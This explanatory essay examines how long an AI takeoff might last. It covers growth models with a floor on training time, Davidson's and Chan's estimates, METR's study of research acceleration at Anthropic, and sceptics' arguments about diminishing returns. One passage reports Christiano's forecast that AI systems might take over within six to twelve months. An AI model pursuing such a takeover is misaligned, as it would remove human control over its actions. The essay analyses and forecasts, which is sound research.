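The initial speed of software progress also varies between the rows. Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long, and Davidson concludes that an explosion starting from a 100-day training run is unlikely to last less than ten months. He makes an exception for improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts, better use of tools and more efficient ways of running a finished model. These are close to the instant improvements that the delay theorem excludes. He calls the work a rough note and has limited confidence in its methods.

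All of the table's figures are times to infinity, because the spreadsheets model retraining as a continuous process with no minimum length. Ord thinks training time would eventually reach a limit that no further improvement could lower. Davidson accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers can't spread the work across enough chips at once, which they must do to halve a training run. Chan and colleagues say the limits of more efficient training and of repeatedly improving an existing model are unclear. The disagreement depends on how short a useful round of improvement could become, which nobody has measured.

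### A beginning, a middle and an end

Ord describes how a takeoff might unfold if the generation time has a floor. At first, human researchers drive growth at a steady exponential rate. As AI does more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Eventually *A* nears a ceiling and levels off.

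In this sequence, the takeoff can naturally be said to start when AI begins to shorten the rounds and to end when improvement levels off. The exponential growth at machine speed depends on each round multiplying *A* by the same factor. If each round instead added the same amount, growth would eventually become linear.

Ord doesn't date the phases, but a made-up example shows how they might fit together. Suppose each round doubles *A*, the first takes 90 days, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before. Without a floor, the rounds add up to 900 days, when *A* becomes infinite. With a floor of seven days, the rounds stop getting shorter after 835 days, when *A* is about 34 million times its starting level. *A* then doubles weekly, reaching about 17 billion times its starting level by day 900. If the ceiling is a trillion times the starting level, *A* can't reach it before about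 day 940.

The floor turns an infinite value into a finite one, but it hardly changes what people living through the takeoff would see, which is about two years and seven months of growth, with the last thousandfold improvement taking ten weeks. A lower ceiling would make more difference, as it does on the continuous curve. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, *A* would reach it while the rounds were still shortening, and the machine-speed phase would never happen.

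Ord's list of possible ceilings includes the best achievable silicon chip, the best achievable neural network and a lack of training data on some subjects. An explosion could also stall earlier because of flaws in the AI that started it. It might therefore end well short of the highest intelligence that physics allows, and two explosions could end at different levels.

### Measures that can reach infinity harmlessly

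Some measures can reach infinity while the system they describe remains ordinary. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. Suppose a system makes four mistakes per thousand hours of work, and its developers remove one of them each year. The average time between mistakes rises from 250 hours to 333, 500 and 1,000, and then becomes infinite. The curve has a singularity, but the system has only improved steadily until it stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

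He thinks the same could happen with the evaluation group METR's time horizon, which rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's tests, but it might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. Efficiency has a similar weakness as a measure. Unlimited computing power might not help an AI with subjects where no computer can check its answers, because much recent progress has come from training on answers that a computer can check.

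Changing the scale can change how growth looks. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, which is logarithmic, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Taking a logarithm can't remove a singularity, though, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Switching to a measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, can remove it.

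A takeoff may therefore not end on the date when some measure becomes infinite. If forecasters used that date for METR's time horizon, they could conclude that the takeoff was complete while AI was still worse than people at important kinds of thinking.

### A takeoff that lasts may still be too short

The time each round takes guarantees a long takeoff only if the takeoff needs many rounds, and Ord's theorem doesn't limit how much one round can achieve. If each round takes three months and doubles *A*, a thousandfold improvement takes ten rounds, or two and a half years. If a single round could produce the whole improvement, it would take three months.

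Fewer and larger rounds would also give people less to react to. Ord warns that bigger jumps between released models would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A long round would give outsiders more time only if they knew what the company was training and had reason to expect a large jump.

He doesn't present his mathematics as reassurance. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human-only rate. Progress would have no singularity, and it would still be exponential if human-only progress is exponential. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that the world will have to decide matters such as the rights of digital beings much faster than human institutions normally work, with no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. Chan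 and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. In the example with a seven-day floor, a government that started this work at the onset of the takeoff and needed three years would finish after the takeoff had ended.

The minimum length of a round is still worth knowing, because it limits how many times anyone could inspect a new system before the next one arrived. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for a model's initial training and for the later training that rewards checkable answers. These figures would show whether the rounds were getting shorter, although he cautions that measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether growth will continue to a singularity.

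## Estimates that put the length at months to a few years

Several forecasters have used growth models with measured rates of AI progress to estimate that a takeoff would last a few months to a few years. Their results are hard to compare because they use different milestones. One forecast measures from when AI could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, another starts only when AI does all AI research, and some give an arrival date but no starting point.

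### Davidson's estimate from 2023

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gave probabilities for the length of his capabilities takeoff, in which the share of cognitive tasks open to automation rises from 20% to 100%. As in his made-up example of training runs, the length depends on the distance to cover, meaning how many times more effective compute the stronger AI needs, and on how fast the effective compute in the largest runs grows. With steady growth, it is

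years = log(distance) / log(growth factor per year).

Davidson's best guess for the distance was a factor of 10,000, though he saw a case for a factor of only 10. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during the takeoff and could grow a hundredfold. Those numbers give very different lengths:

| Distance | Fivefold growth a year | Hundredfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
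| 10 times | 1.4 years | 6 months |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 2 years |

The gap between AI that can do 20% of human cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them might be small. Chimpanzee brains have about a third as many synapses as human brains, and perhaps no amount of training would enable a chimpanzee to do 20% of those tasks. If so, tripling the size of an AI model might be enough to cross the whole gap. That would take about ten times the computing power, because developers usually increase the training data in step with the model. Partial automation is also difficult, because the tasks within a job depend on one another and firms normally take decades to reorganise around new machines. In a quick takeoff they wouldn't have time, so AI that could usefully do a fifth of the work might arrive only shortly before AI that could do all of it.

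The argument for a long distance is that AI has different strengths from people, so it might automate the tasks that suit it long before it could do the rest. Davidson notes that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, using methods that came nowhere near automating everything. The chimpanzee comparison leaves out this possibility because it places all minds on a single scale of intelligence.

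Davidson expected that by the start of the takeoff, AI would already be speeding up AI research, by about 1.3 times on a conservative guess and 1.8 times on a more aggressive one. The effect would then grow, and in his simulations it shortened the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. He also expected spending to rise steeply, since AI at the start of the takeoff could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, while companies were spending only about $20 billion a year on AI software research when he wrote.

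His probabilities assume that AGI arrives by 2100, and he warned that they were "not robust":

| The takeoff lasts less than | Tasks in the world economy | Tasks in AI research | World economy, if AGI is easier to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | – | – |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff looks slower when it is timed from when AI could do 20% of AI research, rather than 20% of the economy's tasks. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so it would reach the research threshold first.

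For the last column, Davidson lowered his median estimate of the operations needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms from 10^36 to about 10^31. In his model, AGI that is easier to build comes sooner and follows a shorter takeoff. If the model is right, someone who becomes convinced that AGI is only a year or two away should also expect a shorter takeoff. Davidson found it hard to produce a takeoff of more than ten years without assuming that AGI needed at least 10^38 operations.

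All these figures cover only the time up to AGI. Davidson separately guessed that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year unless people chose to go more slowly, because AGI would supply so much research labour. He expected actual use to take longer, with about ten years between AI doing 20% of economic tasks and doing more than 95% of them, if AGI reliably did what its developers intended.

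### The seventeen-month calculation

Chan and colleagues measure from the full automation of AI research, the point where Davidson's research clock stops. They calculate the time from then until software improves ten times as fast as it does today, using the growth equation with an excess exponent ε of 0.39, the same value that Li and colleagues use.

Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes 1/1.31, or about 0.76, times as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, the number of doublings *n* must satisfy

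1.31^*n* = 10,

which gives *n* ≈ 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double the efficiency of training. The total is

4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … + 0.76⁸) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

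Most of the acceleration comes late. The first doubling takes four and a half months and the ninth takes about 15 days. Nine doublings at today's pace would take about 40 months, so over the whole period software improves on average only 2.4 times as fast as it does now. For most of the first year, progress could look like that of a good year in the industry. On the same curve, capability becomes infinite less than two months after the seventeen-month mark, so the seventeen-month result is close to the point where the model stops making sense.

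The calculation's endpoint is a pace of research rather than a level of AI ability. Nine doublings make software 512 times as good, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how this measure should weigh more efficient AI against more capable AI. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether superintelligence would arrive before, at or after the seventeen-month mark.

Today's pace is also a cautious assumption for the starting speed. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10^13 tokens (small pieces of text) a day. AI systems produced an average of about 500,000 tokens on each research task that might fill a person's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, though the paper allows a factor of ten either way. If leading companies, which employ thousands of researchers, could suddenly put millions of automated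 ones to work, the first doubling would probably take much less than 4.5 months.

Davidson makes the opposite assumption in the spreadsheets on retraining, which begin at roughly the pace where Chan and colleagues stop. This helps to explain why the versions without retraining reach infinity within eight months. Which starting speed is more realistic depends on how gradually companies automate research, since with gradual automation some of the speed-up would happen before the measured period begins.

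### Where the returns ratio comes from

The value of ε depends on the returns ratio *r*, which researchers estimate from the history of AI. In the standard model, if the number of researchers grows at a steady rate for long enough, software improves at *r* times that rate. Suppose a field's research workforce doubles every two years and its software becomes 2.6 times as efficient over the same period. Since 2.6 is about 2^1.39, each doubling of the workforce produces about 1.39 doublings of efficiency, so *r* is about 1.39.

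After full automation, each doubling of software also doubles the research labour. At this value of *r*, the doubled labour can support 1.39 further doublings of software, so progress speeds up. If *r* were 0.7, it could support only 0.7 of a doubling, and progress would slow down.

Chan and colleagues take their numbers from Ho and Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research and found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, hence ε = 0.39 and *r* = 1.39. The individual estimates of *r* are much less certain than the average suggests. The 90% credible interval runs from 0.727 to 2.094 for one subfield, from 0.380 to 2.708 for another, and from 1.069 to 3.212 for the third. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which there is no explosion.

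The effect on the length is easy to calculate. When the pace has risen tenfold, a doubling takes a tenth as long as at the start, so the sum becomes

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 2^(−ε)), with ε = β(*r* − 1).

With β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, this gives:

| Returns ratio *r* | Source of the value | Time from full automation to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | Low end of one subfield's interval | Never |
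| 1.069 | Low end of another subfield's interval | 7 years |
| 1.2 | Lowest central estimate | 31 months |
| 1.39 | Average used by Chan and colleagues | 17 months |
| 1.9 | Highest central estimate | 9 months |
| 3.212 | Highest value in any interval | 5 months |

Uncertainty about *r* matters much more at the bottom of the range than at the top. A small change near 1 can change the result from a few years to never, while raising *r* from 1.9 to 3.212 shortens it by only about four months. No value of *r* could bring the result below four months, because the first doubling always starts at today's pace. The method therefore can't be used to test the view that a takeoff might last days.

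The data behind *r* are also indirect. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make *r* too low. The calculation also ignores possible shortages of data and of computing power for experiments.

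### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

Growth models need checking against what happens in companies that use AI for their own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts this at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

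The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

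The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the earlier estimate of 1.7, from the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump, with no lasting change in the rate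 of progress. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, and that other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which matches Davidson's more aggressive guess for the start of his takeoff. But companies may have automated AI research further ahead of the rest of the economy than he expected, so the match doesn't prove that AI could already do a fifth of the world's cognitive work. AI remains mainly an assistant in this research, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

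### What a doubled pace implies about research labour

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than double the research labour, and Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version.

Overall capability depends on better software and on more training compute. Let *s* be the growth rate of software and *c* the growth rate of compute. If compute keeps growing as before and software alone has to double the total, its new growth rate *s*′ must satisfy

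*s*′ + *c* = 2(*s* + *c*), so *s*′/*s* = 2 + *c*/*s*.

Software then has to improve 3 times as fast if software and compute were growing at the same rate at the start, and 2.5 times as fast if compute was growing half as quickly. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty, including about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. The result depends heavily on the equal weighting. If labour had two-thirds of the weight, the four-to-nine range would shrink to about three to five.

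In informal polls, employees said that Anthropic's latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, which Cotra notes is close to the earlier figure. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, since people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The agreement between the two numbers is therefore little additional evidence.

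If Cotra is right that software is improving two to three times as fast as the historical estimate, the first doubling in the seventeen-month calculation would take about 1.5 to 2.3 months instead of 4.5. The total would fall to between six and nine months, with the end point set at ten times the new pace. But the calculation starts when AI has taken over all of the research, which has not happened yet, and one company's benchmark scores are a poor proxy for software efficiency.

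### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the study. METR says the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't examine it. METR does describe, in general terms, the redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

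According to Cotra, the missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, and the analysis of what might slow progress. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

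Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His support is useful because he has seen the data, but he isn't independent, and Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public at the time. METR's own team disagreed about some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

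Even with full access, there would have been a gap between benchmarks and research, because the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may be slower. The years used for comparison may also have been unusually slow. METR's figure could still be too low for the near future if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

### How forecasters responded

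METR's study gives a rate of progress, so estimating the length of a takeoff from it requires an assumption about how that rate will change. In November 2026 several forecasters concluded that the rate would rise quickly. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year, though Cotra presents it as naive rather than as a considered forecast.

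The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses two milestones that help measure a takeoff. A *superhuman AI researcher* can take over AI research, and a *top-expert-dominating AI* can automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz reports that the group's forecasters now expect the superhuman researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They put the chance that the more general system arrives before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had previously put his median for the superhuman researcher at around 2030. He said that if METR's estimates are correct, AI's acceleration of research is five months ahead of the scenario.

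These arrival dates also imply something about the length of a takeoff. If the superhuman researcher comes first and the more general system arrives before 2028, at most about fourteen months can separate them, counting from November 2026. The group's forecasters therefore give at least a 35% chance to a takeoff of that length or less, measured between these two systems' arrivals. The chance could be considerably higher, because a short takeoff might also start in late 2027 and end in 2028.

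Christiano gave three days of talks on the subject that month and discussed it in a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel. According to Mowshowitz, he predicted very rapid progress very soon and thought that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. He was forecasting the time until a takeover, whereas his 2018 test concerns the order in which economic doublings occur, so the two can't be compared directly. The forecast could come true before world output had doubled over a four-year period, in which case the takeoff might well be fast by that test.

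Mowshowitz agrees that superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that the forecasters should have revised their forecasts months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying, and doubts that opinions should depend so much on the exact points on one graph.

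Recent forecasting errors give some support to the shorter estimates. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had given about a 4% chance to trends accelerating as they did. If METR is right, both underestimated the pace. But METR's study is both the main reason to think they were wrong and the largest influence on the AI Futures Project's new dates, so the errors and the new dates are not independent evidence.

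The marks show which of the resulting numbers belong together:

| Estimate | Start mark | End mark | Method and main inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, economy | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do 100% | Growth model; AGI needs 10,000 times more effective compute | 50% chance of less than 3 years |
| Davidson, research | AI could do 20% of AI research | AI could do 100% | Same model | 30% chance of less than 3 years |
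| Davidson, after AGI | AGI | Superintelligence | Judgement; abundant AI labour | Probably less than 1 year |
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation of AI research | Software improves ten times as fast as today | Growth equation; first doubling of 4.5 months, ε = 0.39 | About 17 months |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Several extrapolations, with METR's study the largest influence | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
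| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Naive extrapolation of METR's result | Less than 1 year |

The AI Futures Project's forecast implies a longer takeoff if the start is set earlier. If the takeoff began in October 2025, when the scores of Anthropic's models began to rise faster, and ended at the end of 2027 with AI able to automate all white-collar work, it would have lasted about 27 months. Almost half of that time had passed when METR published its study.

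## The view that the transition would take many years or not accelerate at all

Most estimates of months to a few years assume that AI will speed up its own development faster than new ideas become harder to find. Sceptics accept that AI already helps to build better AI, but some think this help is too weak to set off an intelligence explosion. Others expect that even if software improved very fast, the rest of the economy would change only as fast as factories, laws and working habits do.

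### How strong the loop is now

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, but he thinks that improving it meets diminishing returns at every step, and that handing all the research to AI would not remove them. His chart of the loop's strength uses a model by nine economists.

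Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. In the notation used so far, their measure of the loop's strength is

*s* = *r* × *m*,

where *r* is the returns ratio and *m* is the percentage by which research effort grows when software becomes 1% more efficient. The acceleration is self-sustaining if *s* is above 1. Research effort here combines human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power they use for experiments. The model assumes that all three build on existing software in the same way, so that the history of human research can be a guide to what AI research would achieve.

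The seventeen-month calculation sets *m* at 1, because once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the workforce. People still do much of the work today, so *m* is lower. Even if *r* is 1.39, the loop can be too weak to pass the threshold now and still pass it later, as AI takes over more of the research.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has added about 9% since coding agents came into use. That puts *s* at about 0.6, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam's figure implies that *s* is only 0.1 to 0.2. Both use the same model, so the difference presumably comes from their inputs.

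A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. A 1% improvement leads to a further *s*%, then a further *s*²%, and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − *s*)%. On Naam's figure, software in the long run improves about 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as it would without the loop. If *s* is 0.6, it improves 2.5 times as fast.

METR's study of Anthropic, published after Naam's post, fits the higher figure better. Naam argued that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Cotra estimates that software at Anthropic is improving two to three times as fast, which would put *s* between 0.5 and 0.67 if AI caused the whole speed-up and the pace has now settled. If the pace is still climbing without extra people or computing power, *s* could already be above 1.

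### Why the estimates differ so much

All of these values are uncertain. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called their paper's calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

The returns ratio alone could be on either side of 1, depending on the growth rates that go into it. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They found no data on how much computing power companies spend on running AI researchers. Suppose that research effort as a whole triples every year. Then *r* is the logarithm of the yearly growth in efficiency divided by the logarithm of 3, and the estimates of efficiency growth in their paper give very different results:

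| What the estimate of efficiency covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 |
| Initial training, another estimate | 3 times | 1.00 |
| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.14 |
| All stages, a later estimate | 10 times | 2.10 |

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a similarly open conclusion using a different model, in which greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks and greater efficiency lets it do more work on the tasks it already does. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough but that efficiency is close to the borderline. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency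 contributes more to the spread of outcomes than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has required more research spending. Their own model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because the models that predict an explosion already allow for ideas getting harder to find. Even if *r* were 1.39, a company that relied on human researchers would have to increase its research effort about 2.2-fold a year to keep tripling its software efficiency annually.

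### How much research AI can do alone

Naam's other main evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached an 80% success rate on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and the July result was close to the average for the period.

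Benchmarks suggest that AI can complete much longer tasks than it does in OpenAI's own research. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam applies Epoch AI's rule of thumb, that five points on its index roughly double METR's task length, and gets about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times the length in OpenAI's research. The *AI 2027* scenario had forecast about 11 hours for July 2026, or 44 times the length in OpenAI's research. Naam warns that the comparison is inexact because the tasks differ, but he thinks it shows that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest. Fully automated research would require AI to complete many connected tasks reliably over weeks or months.

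This is good evidence that full automation had not arrived by July. It is weaker evidence of how strong the loop is, because an AI that needs frequent correction can still make its users much faster. A 14% failure rate on short tasks is tolerable when a researcher can spot the failures and try again. Anthropic's data also show AI contributing heavily to research without fully automating it. Naam points out that the company's models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of research tasks but complete none entirely on their own, while Chan and colleagues describe 26% of the work in August as autonomous under high-level human supervision.

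The need for human help could also disappear quickly. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming, because computers can check many of the answers and AI can practise thousands of times. In those fields, AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Naam himself notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

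He also doubts that large numbers of AI researchers would make up for their weaknesses. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but helps them much less with harder ones. If so, the estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers is a poor guide to how many breakthroughs they would make. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts more repetition and waste as companies add agents and computing power. It cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the argument that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

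Naam acknowledges that there are fewer experiments on large groups of agents than he would like. Speed may also matter more than he allows, since a company could use it to test many more ideas, including some that improve the underlying model.

### How long a takeoff lasts if the returns ratio is 1 or less

Suppose that AI has taken over all the research, so that *m* is 1 and the outcome depends on *r*. If *r* is exactly 1, software keeps doubling at a constant rate, and if *r* is lower, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table uses the same inputs as the seventeen-month calculation, with a first doubling of 4.5 months:

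| Returns ratio *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about 1,000,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.76 times | 18 months | 19 months |
| 1 | The same | 3 years 9 months | 7 years 6 months |
| 0.727 | 1.21 times | 10 years | 80 years |

The choice of end point hardly matters if *r* is 1.39, because the last ten doublings take about a month. But if *r* is 1, moving the end point from a thousandfold to a millionfold improvement doubles the length of the takeoff. Steady growth has no natural end point, so estimating how long the transition lasts then requires choosing a level of capability or an economic threshold, such as Baumann's 90% of the world economy.

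Returns could diminish even more sharply. A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, describes a machine whose intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level. A machine with a million times the baseline intelligence would improve only twice as fast as one with a thousand times the baseline, and growth would be barely faster than linear. The post calls it plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in computer chess, but says nobody knows.

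Progress that doesn't accelerate can still be fast. The table starts from today's pace, but if the first fully automated workforce made research ten times as fast, all its times would be a tenth as long. Software would then improve a thousandfold in four and a half months if *r* were 1, and in about a year if *r* were 0.727. A sceptic who wants to show that the transition would take many years therefore has to argue both that *r* is low and that full automation would bring no large initial jump in speed.

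### Spurts that stop and abilities that don't spread

The loop could be strong enough to start an acceleration and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of model development than others, which would produce "growth spurts". If training a model involves two processes that each use one unit of computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, the total falls from 2 units to 1.001, so overall efficiency only about doubles. Further gains in the improved process then add almost nothing until AI can improve the other one too. Some processes also have little room to improve. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that.

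An acceleration might also be limited to the abilities that AI research needs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capability that improves algorithms from the broad capability that raises economic output. Only the narrow kind has to feed back into research for software progress to accelerate. AI could become superhuman at optimising code and proving theorems while its judgement in medicine or management improved much more slowly. Reed (2026) argues similarly in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence across all fields.

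Limited data is one reason to expect uneven progress. According to Chan and colleagues, after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of AI progress. Models can instead practise on tasks whose answers can be checked, but fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. A central question in the dispute is therefore how far skills learned from checkable tasks carry over to other work.

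### Experiments, chips and power

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. A fixed supply of computing power for experiments could stop an explosion even after AI has taken over all the research.

If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling the efficiency of software would double the AI workforce but raise total research effort by only half a doubling, so *m* would be 0.5. With *r* at 1.39, *s* would then be about 0.7, and progress would slow down. Better software could also make experiments need less computing power, which would raise *m*, but that depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data rule out a software explosion if experiments have to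 grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they do. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

Companies could respond by buying more chips. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the total stock would grow about fivefold in seventeen months, while software improves 512-fold in the seventeen-month calculation. Building the factories and power supplies needed to speed up chip production takes years, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital could slow the growth of computing.

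The incentive to overcome these limits would be strong. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office worker. If it earned $20 or even $200 an hour, investors would put trillions of dollars into making more, and the revenue from those chips would pay for still more. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a fuller version of their model and add its strength to that of the software loop. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops together added more than 0.4, AI progress would accelerate even though the software loop alone would be too weak to cause this. They expect the economic loops to work more slowly, so an explosion of this kind would probably last years rather than months.

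Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that sceptics often focus on hardware. Chan and colleagues reply that software improvements don't need new factories. Slow chip production therefore limits a software explosion only to the extent that research needs more chips than companies already have.

### From better software to a changed economy

Even a complete software explosion would leave most of the world's physical work undone. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test and approve. An AI that designed it instantly would shorten the process from ten years to eight. Likewise, once an AI had designed a robot, companies would still have to build the robots, install them and reorganise work around them.

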